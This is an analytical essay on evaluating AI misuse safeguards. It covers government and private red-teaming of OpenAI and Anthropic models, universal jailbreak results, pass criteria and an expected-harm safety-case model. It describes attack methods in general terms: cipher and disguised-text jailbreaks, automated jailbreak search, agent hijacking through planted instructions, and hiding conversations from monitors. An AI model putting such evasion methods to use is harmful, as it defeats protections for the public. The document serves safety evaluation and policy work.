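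Unlike an independent group that tests a model once, the developer can also rerun every old jailbreak after each fix and bring back the same outside firms to test successive models. Repeat work lets those firms learn the developer's policies and improve their methods.

However, the developer also chooses the test, which can change the result a great deal. On OpenAI's own biology set, Astra replied safely to nearly all of the severe requests. OpenAI also reports a test by SecureBio, which used its own set of requests. In that test, a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same version answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio may be stricter about what a model should refuse, and it had noted that the answers the earlier model let through varied a lot in risk. But a reader who saw only the result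 from OpenAI's set would think that hardly anything was left to fix, so OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both.

The choice of a pass criterion matters even more when the developer hasn't published one. A company that decides what is "sufficient" after seeing the results can find a reason to accept them, even without being dishonest. Its staff have worked on the model for months, they know competitors are about to release theirs, and a borderline result is easy to explain away. The schedule adds to the pressure. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch, which would have left little time to repair and retest the safeguards if it had found another serious problem.

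Developers can reply that safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Security teams often build a proof of concept, a small demonstration that attackers could use a flaw, to decide which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard cyber safeguards and 92% with the settings that OpenAI gives to verified defenders. A rule that no jailbreak may ever succeed would push developers to block even more of this work, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind.

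This reply is a convincing argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. False positives annoy paying customers, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce them. According to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), from the technology blog TecAdmin, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests. The harm from a successful jailbreak, however, falls mostly on people who aren't customers. A developer also has its reputation and legal position to protect, but these are unlikely to always give it the same priorities as the public.

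Developers also say that they can't publish everything, because a detailed report would help attackers. For this reason, OpenAI's system card omits some information that is in its internal Safeguards Report. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, member firms think specific weaknesses should stay private until a fix is ready or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed. They think full threat models and detailed methods should go only to trusted experts and government agencies.

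This is reasonable, since a working jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to a researcher. But the same guidance recommends publishing the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the limitations. It also suggests publishing rough figures for effort, such as the hours testers spent trying to get a model to perform at its best. Some of the experts behind it want even more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. The guidance covers biology evaluations in general, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. OpenAI could publish how many hours its four firms spent on Astra, and what result would have delayed the launch, without helping anyone attack the model.

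## How government institutes test safeguards

Red-teamers at AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, often see parts of a model's safeguards that customers can't. Unlike the developer's own team, they have no product to launch. They usually tell the developer about a weakness long before the public hears of it, if the public ever does. Much of what outsiders know about their methods therefore comes from the companies they test.

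### How AISI runs a test

UK AISI tries to start testing before a model's release, while the developer can still change the safeguards. In its early lessons, AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, staff spend a week or two on tests that include new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming. The most thorough tier includes full expert red-teaming and can take several weeks. AISI called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and said a key difficulty was doing rigorous work in the short time before a release.

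AISI's red-teamers test safeguards by posing as attackers and looking for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such project, which tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. When the work began in May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The red-teamers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for harmful content. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately, and it disabled account bans. This is called grey-box access because the testers see some, but not all, of the system's inner workings.

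Red-teamers save a lot of time when they can read the monitor's reasoning and test a model without guardrails. The reasoning shows why an attempt failed, and the model provides a baseline. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then adapt it to more protected ones.

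When AISI finds a jailbreak, it privately tells the developer, which changes the safeguards. AISI then attacks them again. During their 2025 project, the AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. In response to AISI's reports, OpenAI retrained classifiers on some of the jailbreaks, changed how it enforced its policies, and fixed product settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

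The second attack matters because a developer can block a reported jailbreak without fixing the weakness behind it. Anthropic says government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the one attack. That restructuring may have led to its exchange classifier.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the 2025 project. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Someone trying this from an ordinary account would probably have been caught and eventually banned. People who get a finished attack from somebody else are harder to catch this way because they can skip the failed attempts that raise the flags.

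### What CAISI does

CAISI is part of NIST, the American government's standards agency. NIST says the centre's machine learning and cybersecurity scientists help American developers find security problems. CAISI and AISI both tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them the classifiers' scores as they worked, its internal safeguards reports, and a list of weaknesses it already knew about. At critical times the teams were in touch every day.

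The government testers used hidden instructions, ciphers and other disguised text to get past early classifiers. They also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic credits most of these findings to the two institutes jointly, so CAISI's own contribution is unclear.

CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is easier to assess, although it examined whether an outsider could attack someone using the product, rather than whether a user could get harmful help from it. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which CAISI's team at first considered useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI system reads. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker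 control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A less persistent team, or one without expertise in both conventional hacking and AI, might have reported two harmless flaws. This is another example of the elicitation problem, which arose here even though the testers were capable and the developer cooperated.

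CAISI also publishes evaluations of Chinese models, which it can test without the developer's help when the weights are public. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, a common jailbreaking technique got R1-0528 to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This test was more like FAR.AI's prepared attacks than AISI's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards, and it did not measure how long any of the models would withstand a skilled team.

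CAISI's comparison calls for some caution because CAISI also exists to help the American companies in it. But the gap is very large, and anyone can download R1-0528 and test it against known jailbreaks. CAISI's private findings about American models are much harder to verify.

### AISI's results from 2024 and 2025

AISI published its first safeguard results in May 2024, for five models that it didn't name. Basic attacks got the models to comply at least once in five attempts in 90% to 100% of cases. The safeguards therefore offered very little protection, since an attacker can easily try five times. A single attempt may be much less reliable than these figures suggest. If each attempt works 37% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of five will work 90% of the time. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the classifiers that protect today's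 leading models.

By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. This doesn't rule out improvement since 2024, because the result doesn't measure how hard each jailbreak was to find.

The effort needed to break safeguards has risen for some models. In tests for biological misuse, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and over seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. AISI links this progress to extra layers of safeguards, such as better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

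Other developers had made much less progress. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent models, while other models took specialists many hours to break. According to AISI, the difference usually depended on how much a company had put into building and testing its defences, and on which models it chose to protect best.

Davies also observed that the same model could have strong safeguards against biological misuse and weak ones elsewhere. This may be partly because requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. Coverage was uneven even within a single category, where models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

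Models with downloadable weights were the hardest to protect because users can remove the safeguards. AISI broke their safeguards about as quickly as those of the less well-defended closed models. Closed models can have a milder form of the same problem when developers let customers retrain them or use them without some of the safeguards. AISI saw early signs that leaving harmful material out of the training data could help, but it wasn't clear how precisely this method could remove dangerous knowledge.

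AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack in data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. It compared how often attacks succeeded on each model with the model's score on a set of difficult science questions. Differences in score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in size).

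Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands a cipher or an obscure language that its monitor doesn't, an attacker can use it to hold a harmful conversation with the model that the monitor can't read. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models can follow complicated ciphers that weaker ones can't. The competition data cover many kinds of harmful request, though, so they provide little evidence about heavily defended areas such as biology.

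AISI still considers safeguards useful. It expects any given capability to become cheaper to build, so that someone will eventually offer it without protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay that moment and give governments and defenders time to prepare. By this reasoning, a model that takes seven hours to break is a real improvement on one that takes 10 minutes, especially if few people could do those seven hours of work.

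### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026, AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities and safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the universal jailbreak AISI developed in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many turns. Supplying the requests gave OpenAI no advantage here, though a developer could in principle pick ones its safeguards handle well.

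OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The public knows that an earlier version failed but has no independent evidence on whether the final one works.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Sol and the mid-range version, Terra, also have new classifiers, similar to Fable 5's probe, that can pause a reply while another system checks it.

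AISI attacked these safeguards in several rounds before the launch, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The red-teamers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to make it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

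Cyber also appears to have been a weak area in OpenAI's own figures. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of biological cases but only 80.6% of cyber cases. These aren't the rates for ordinary traffic, but a monitor that misses about one in five hard cases gives red-teamers many chances to get past it.

OpenAI's stated aim is to make an attacker spend considerable time and effort to find a universal jailbreak, not to rule such jailbreaks out. A few hours doesn't sound like considerable time, even for experts. OpenAI can fairly reply that AISI's experts had information that no criminal would have, and that a criminal would also have to avoid getting banned. It therefore matters how much longer the work would take without that information, but the system card doesn't include this.

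These results are for the July version of the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company released new versions of Sol and of the smallest model, Luna, in August with the same set of safeguards. ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, continued to use the July versions. People who used "GPT-5.6 Sol" that August may therefore have been using different models.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears harder to jailbreak, but most of the evidence comes from tests by OpenAI and the private firms it hired. AISI published a study of Astra that month, but it concerns the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the red-teamers who jailbroke GPT-5.6 within hours would need longer with Astra.

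### Why AISI and FAR.AI got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for its leaderboard in the week of 13 July, days after the model's launch. It found no universal jailbreak in any of the five domains it tested, including cyber.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| When | Several rounds before the launch on 9 July | The week of 13 July |
| Access | The monitor's reasoning, exact policies and live classifier labels | The developer's ordinary interface for paying customers |
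| Attacks | Developed by experts who adapted to the safeguards | 1,500 prepared attacks that didn't adapt |
| Tasks | Cyber requests, including long tasks | Chat requests with at most a scripted follow-up |
| Result | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreak in any domain |

The difference in attacks probably matters most. AISI often needed only hours, so it didn't succeed just by trying for longer. Its experts could work out why an attempt had failed and change it, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same whatever the model replied. Timm and colleagues note that prepared attacks tend to stop making progress on the best-defended models, and that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against them.

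OpenAI's own work supports this explanation. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated, adaptive search for universal jailbreaks and found some. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cyber tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none.

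AISI's inside information must also have helped, but it's unclear how much. It can't be essential for every attack of this kind, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026, is designed for models that the attacker can see only from outside. AISI says that this automated attack, which later did so well in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A real attacker who ran it would probably be flagged many times and might lose many accounts before succeeding.

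Someone who had never seen the monitor's reasoning could still copy a jailbreak that AISI's red-teamers had used that reasoning to develop. Grey-box tests therefore exaggerate the danger from a leaked jailbreak less than they exaggerate the danger from an attacker who starts from scratch.

The fixes made between the two tests are a weaker explanation. Because of them, AISI's own jailbreaks might have failed by the week of 13 July, but FAR.AI used different attacks. Some of FAR.AI's attacks might have worked on an earlier version, because OpenAI had spent more than a month strengthening the safeguards in response to findings from AISI and four private firms. However, AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to the old ones. If AISI had attacked the launch version with the same access, it would probably have found another, as AISI itself expected.

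The tasks and pass thresholds also differed. The system card doesn't give AISI's threshold for GPT-5.6, so an attack might do well on AISI's tasks and still fall below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. FAR.AI's automated judges also missed 11.4% of successful cyber jailbreaks, although this was their lowest miss rate in any domain. A borderline jailbreak could go undetected for these reasons, but this is less likely for one as strong as AISI's for GPT-5.5, which worked on every request.

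The results for GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. AISI broke its cyber safeguards in six hours, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak a couple of months later. This makes it less likely that the results for Sol were a fluke, but it doesn't help separate the causes, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards between the two tests too.

Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on a pre-launch version of Sol would show how much difference the fixes made. Giving AISI's team ordinary accounts, with bans switched on, would show how much it relied on its special access. Until someone runs these tests, the most reasonable conclusion is that Sol's safeguards stop people who try known techniques in new combinations, but not a skilled team that studies the safeguards closely with the developer's help. A skilled team without that help would do better than the first group and worse than the second, and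 that case matters most for judging the risk from serious criminals or hostile states.

### The limits of government access

The institutes have the advantages of independence and security expertise. Anthropic treats their work as a complement to its public bounties, which attract more people and more varied attacks but may miss subtle weaknesses.

This testing depends on the developers' consent. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a voluntary collaboration and says the companies provided the access AISI needed. More companies are joining, including Microsoft, whose partnership with AISI, announced in May 2026, includes safeguard testing. But a developer still decides which version AISI gets and when. Even when everyone cooperates, a technical problem can leave the final safeguards unchecked, as happened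 with GPT-5.5.

Depending on consent may also make an institute more tactful in public, since an embarrassed company could offer less access next time. The GPT-5.6 findings are blunt, which suggests that this hasn't been a great problem so far. However, OpenAI published them in its own words, in a system card that doesn't give the number of rounds, the number of jailbreaks, or how long each one took. The public often learns what a government institute found from the company it tested. The 2025 accounts of the institutes' work also came from the companies, and AISI's own post mostly directs readers to those accounts.

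The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often leaves out the models' names when it publishes its own results. It says that its trends report isn't meant to compare specific models or developers, so readers can't tell which model's safeguards broke in 10 minutes. Leaving out the names presumably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and it avoids directing attackers to the weakest product. But a hospital or bank choosing between models can't use the results, and the company with the weak safeguards feels no pressure from its customers. FAR.AI, which didn't need special access, named all the models it tested.

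Full expert red-teaming can also take several weeks, and a developer close to a launch may not want to wait. UK AISI says that because red-teaming is so labour-intensive, it usually covers fewer areas than automated tests and tries each scenario only once. The results for any one model may therefore depend heavily on which experts worked on it and how lucky they were.

The institutes also have two jobs that can conflict. AISI tells the government how dangerous a model is, and it helps the developer make the model safer. When AISI said in 2025 that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger, it was partly judging the results of its own advice. This seems less serious than a company grading its own product, and AISI went on to break the safeguards of later OpenAI models. But it is a good reason to also want tests by people who didn't help improve the safeguards.

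Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to the lack of standard methods at the British and American institutes. Some critics add that results from such different tests can't justify calling a model safe or unsafe. Without standard methods, results are hard to compare. But if every institute ran the same fixed attacks, developers would learn to block them, and testers would no longer adapt their attacks, which is what made AISI's results on GPT-5.6 so different from FAR.AI's. It would be more useful for the institutes to agree on what they record, such as the hours spent, the access they had and the version they attacked.

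Neither institute can stop a release on its own. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 every time it tested the model and expected to find more, but OpenAI made the decision to launch, relying on an internal report as it later did for Astra. AISI's work led to repairs that might not otherwise have happened, and OpenAI has committed to further testing with AISI now that the model is on sale. OpenAI also decides whether that testing continues and how much access AISI gets.

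## What counts as a pass

Whether GPT-5.6's safeguards passed depends on what they had to achieve, and people disagree about that. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* splits the problem into what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. There are at least six possible pass criteria, and each gives the wrong result in some realistic case.

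### Rules about jailbreaks and effort

The simplest rule is that testers must find no jailbreak at all. This avoids arguments about thresholds, and where one successful jailbreak could kill thousands of people, one may well be too many. But Davies reported a 100% success rate for jailbreaks across frontier models, so no leading model would pass an honest test. In practice, requiring unbreakable safeguards would mean not releasing the model. A model could pass only if its testers weren't good enough, so the rule rewards weak testing.

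A less strict rule allows narrow jailbreaks and requires only that testers find no universal jailbreak within a stated effort, such as 1,000 expert hours. This rule suits harms that take many steps, such as building a weapon, and testers can record both the effort and the result. But Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, which outside experts broke, would have passed almost any such rule if judged on the bounty alone.

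A number of hours also doesn't show which attackers the safeguards would stop. A developer can therefore tie the threshold to a threat actor, for example by requiring that a jailbreak take more time and money than a novice with a few months and $30,000 would spend. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would be judged against different kinds of attacker. This gives the threshold a rationale, since safeguards that deter a casual attacker may not deter a state agency. But attackers share their work, so the effort needed to invent an attack is a poor measure of the effort needed to reuse it. The attack that AISI used to break a model in 10 minutes was publicly known and may have taken its inventor weeks.

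### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Another approach is to require a model to withstand a set of known attacks. FAR.AI published such a rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with its leaderboard in July 2026. It requires developers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art" safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable form of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyber attacks. The list consists of the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection and their combinations. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are left to a later version.

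Timm and colleagues argue that deciding how much security is enough takes deep risk modelling, while setting a minimum is much easier. Several developers already run the necessary defences, and descriptions of them are public, so a company that falls below the minimum can't plausibly claim that nobody knows how to do better. The recommended defences include monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning or internal activations, independent filters on inputs and outputs, and training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the minimum a condition for selling to the public sector.

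Timm and colleagues write that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", because the standard omits some attacks, some kinds of harm, and all failures other than misuse. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not those of AISI's experts.

Failing is more informative than passing, but FAR.AI's claim about it is also limited. A failure guarantees "a lack of state-of-the-art security", but not that the model is dangerous, since a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon could also fail. The standard's wording also leaves room for dispute over what is "reasonable" or "readily discoverable". FAR.AI's test settles this with 1,500 attacks and a 75% threshold, but the standard contains neither number, so a developer that wants to know in advance whether its model complies would probably have to run FAR.AI's test.

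### Rules about risk

The remaining two criteria concern the risk that a release adds. One allows a release if the model poses no more risk than models already on the market. A serious argument for this criterion is that an attacker can switch models when one refuses, so strong safeguards on one product may protect few people if an equally capable product is easy to break.

FAR.AI accepts that attackers look for the model that is easiest to break, but concludes that the models with the weakest safeguards need to improve. That conclusion seems better than the market rule, under which Grok 4.5's release would have allowed every equally capable model to launch with safeguards that cost about $58 to break, and developers would have had no reason to do better. A more capable model would also add risk even if its safeguards were as strong as its rivals'.

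The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a more careful comparison. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code may skip publishing some summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar mitigations to a smaller one. The baseline in this example is a model that the company has shown to be safe, rather than any model already on sale.

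The last criterion is that expected harm must stay below a limit. It is the only one that measures what people care about, and it combines capabilities, safeguards and attackers in a single measure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes that developers justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use. For misuse, the developer has to show that the risk is "tolerably low", either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because safeguards keep people from using it.

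A limit on expected harm is a better rule in principle than a count of jailbreaks, but it depends on estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. A developer that halves its estimate of the number of attackers also halves the expected harm, without changing the model. A limit on expected harm therefore needs more outside scrutiny than a count of jailbreaks.

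### AISI's five steps

UK AISI's guide to safeguard evaluation doesn't pick one of these criteria. It sets out an order of work that developers can use with any of them:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers and the assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards that the deployed system will have.
3. Gather and document evidence, such as red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
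4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can make an old result obsolete.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan show that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

AISI also recommends showing the final justification to relevant outsiders and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

It matters whether a developer sets its pass rule before or after seeing the result, because almost any result passes some reasonable rule. One attack got past Anthropic's production classifiers on six or seven of the eight questions. The classifiers pass if the rule is that no attack gets past them on all eight, but fail if the rule is that no attack gets past them on more than five. They also pass if the rule is only that they allow fewer attacks per query than the first version did. A developer that has written down one of these rules beforehand can't switch to another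 once it sees the result.

A written requirement also has to be specific. AISI's example is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. Taken literally, that is the rule against any jailbreak, which no leading model meets. A model could pass or fail the requirement if it also specified who the attacker is and how much effort they put in.

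Developers already accept fixing some thresholds early. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a developer must do more. But the capability thresholds it describes identify only when a model could be dangerous without mitigation and so needs safeguards. Developers need a separate rule for deciding when those safeguards are good enough. A list of safeguards can't serve as that rule. In its survey of biological safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum declined to name an ideal combination because researchers are still working out how to measure the safeguards' resilience.

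The lack of a stated bar also affects regulation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. A regulator can't do much with a framework that promises "sufficient" safeguards but puts off defining "sufficient".

Even a precise requirement can fail if the developer may retake the test. Suppose testers need 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with a constant chance of success per hour, and the model passes if they find none in 40 hours. It then has a 67% chance of passing. If the developer patches each attack that testers find but leaves other weaknesses just as easy to exploit, the chance of passing at least once rises to 89% with two attempts and 96% with three. The requirement should therefore also specify how many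 attempts are allowed and what a repair has to achieve before a new test counts.

### From attack effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers from Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, follows a hypothetical developer through all five steps. The developer first chooses a limit on the expected harm its AI assistant may add, measured for example in deaths per year. It then has to show that the assistant stays below that limit.

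Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. The developer hides these requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers may attempt the requests in any order, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's. The developer pays them bonuses for success and avoids red-teamers who own shares in the company, because they would gain from a launch.

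The developer also has to test its patching realistically. A red-teamer with a new universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests between two daily updates, while a real attacker could make use of only a few answers in that time. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three answered requests during the test.

The next step is an uplift model, which converts the time that red-teamers spent evading the safeguards into expected harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and how long different people would persist before giving up, written as a distribution f(t). They also estimate p(t), the chance that someone who works for a time t succeeds. The expected harm per year is then

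R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across people who give up at different times. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the harm that the release adds. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected one, which is presumably a misprint.)

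Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests per week to an unprotected assistant, so r requests take r/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes E(r) extra weeks, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later. Safeguards reduce harm because some people give up in the meantime.

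### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100 people attempt a certain kind of attack. Ninety give up after 4 weeks and ten continue for 30 weeks, for a total of 660 weeks of work. Each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a person's chance of success without an assistant, and 0.1 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. A successful attack causes $1 billion of damage, and the developer has set a limit of $200 million a year on the expected damage its assistant may add. Red-teaming suggests that an attacker needs 10 weeks to find a universal jailbreak, which then takes no time to use.

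Without the assistant, attackers are expected to succeed 0.066 times a year, causing $66 million of damage. An unprotected assistant would raise this to $660 million. With safeguards, the 90 casual attackers give up before they find a jailbreak, so they do no better than without the assistant and account for 0.036 successes. The ten persistent attackers have 20 weeks left after their search, which gives 0.2 successes. The total expected damage is $236 million, which is $170 million more than without the assistant, so the assistant passes.

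The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Added expected damage per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | $170 million | Pass |
| Finding a jailbreak takes 5 weeks | $220 million | Fail |
| The search takes 10 weeks on average but varies from person to person | About $230 million | Fail |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage per success | $340 million | Fail |
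| The assistant doubles its effect on the weekly chance of success | $370 million | Fail |
| Somebody publishes a working jailbreak | $594 million | Fail |

A published jailbreak has the largest effect in the table because attackers no longer have to search for one, which leaves the assistant effectively without safeguards. If each attacker has to search alone, the guesses about attackers and the model's capability affect the result more than the red-teaming does. Halving the search time raises the added damage by $50 million, while doubling the number of attempts raises it by $170 million. The number of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for a kind of attack that has rarely happened, and ten times as many attempts would bring the added damage to $1.7 billion.

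Variation in search time also affects the result. If the weekly chance of finding a jailbreak is constant and the average search takes 10 weeks, about a third of the casual attackers will find one within their four weeks. That alone would turn the pass into a fail, so a developer that enters only the average search time will underestimate the risk.

The paper's formula would also give a lower figure than the example, $134 million instead of $170 million. The formula assumes that attackers keep trying to use the assistant even when they would do better without it, so it counts the time casual attackers waste as a benefit of the safeguards. The paper concedes that some of its assumptions are false but says developers can make all of them cautious. Making this assumption cautious would require a correction like the one in the example.

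So the model is probably more useful for setting a requirement than for predicting harm. If search times vary, the example stays just below the limit when finding a jailbreak takes an average of 13 weeks, or 520 hours of full-time work. By the rule of three, testers who are no better than the attackers would have to search for about 1,560 hours without success to support that figure. The developer can write this number down before the test, and critics can dispute the assumptions behind it.

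### Watching for trouble after launch

A safety case can go out of date quickly because many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is on sale. Most of them intend no harm, but some publish what they find. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case* therefore keeps its red team working after the launch. Red-teamers may search for months, watch social media, and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer feeds their results into the uplift model and has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the forecast approaches the limit.

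The paper tests this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all safeguards. With its example settings, one month is fast enough because attackers need time to make progress, and risk takes three months to cross the limit. A month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. In the invented example, where success can come in any week, a month with a public jailbreak would add about $35 million to the year's total, pushing it just over the limit.

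The finished safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones: that the assistant adds no serious risk by any route other than the one studied, that the tests err on the side of caution, and that the developer will react in time and keep the safeguards in place. This makes it easier to see where an argument is weak. But the paper supports several of these claims only with "expert assessment", and it describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

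Companies have published less complete evidence than this. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had given decent evidence of robust safeguards against biological misuse, but "not a full valid safety case". It found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report.

### From N hours to a release

If skilled testers find no universal jailbreak in N hours, a developer without an uplift model can conclude that the language model is safe to release only by making four more assumptions. The developer must assume that attackers are comparable to the testers, that the test covers everything that matters, that the system will stay the same, and that narrow jailbreaks are tolerable.

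If the testers are experts with inside information, each of their hours is probably worth many of a novice's, which helps the argument. But N should also be compared with the total hours of everyone who will attack the model, since one person can share a universal jailbreak with the rest. A large N can show that a lone attacker will probably fail, but it is much weaker evidence that the public as a whole will. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes about 3,300 hours on average. A 1,000-hour test would find nothing 74% of the time, but if 10,000 people then each spent an hour on the released model, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them found a jailbreak.

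It is hard to test everything in scope because there are many ways to cause harm and many ways to reach a model. *An Example Safety Case* suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, on the theory that safeguards that hold for those tasks will hold for the rest of the category. This is sensible if experts can defend the choice of tasks, but it doesn't help with a product that nobody tested. For example, a thousand hours of testing in chat can't show that the safeguards hold during a long coding task. GovAI therefore wants developers to judge safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model.

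The deployed system may also differ from the one that testers attacked. AISI could not check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier after launch. Loosening a classifier may be reasonable, but it makes earlier testing weaker evidence about the current safeguards. Attackers' tools also improve, so a null result becomes weaker evidence over time even if the developer changes nothing. Continued testing can make up for this if the developer is willing to restrict access when the results are bad.

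The assumption about narrow jailbreaks is the easiest to overlook. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and a narrow one takes half an hour, someone with 20 questions can get all the answers in 10 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This would show up in the time curves in *An Example Safety Case*, which count answers however the red-teamer gets them, but not in a report of "no universal jailbreak in 100 hours".

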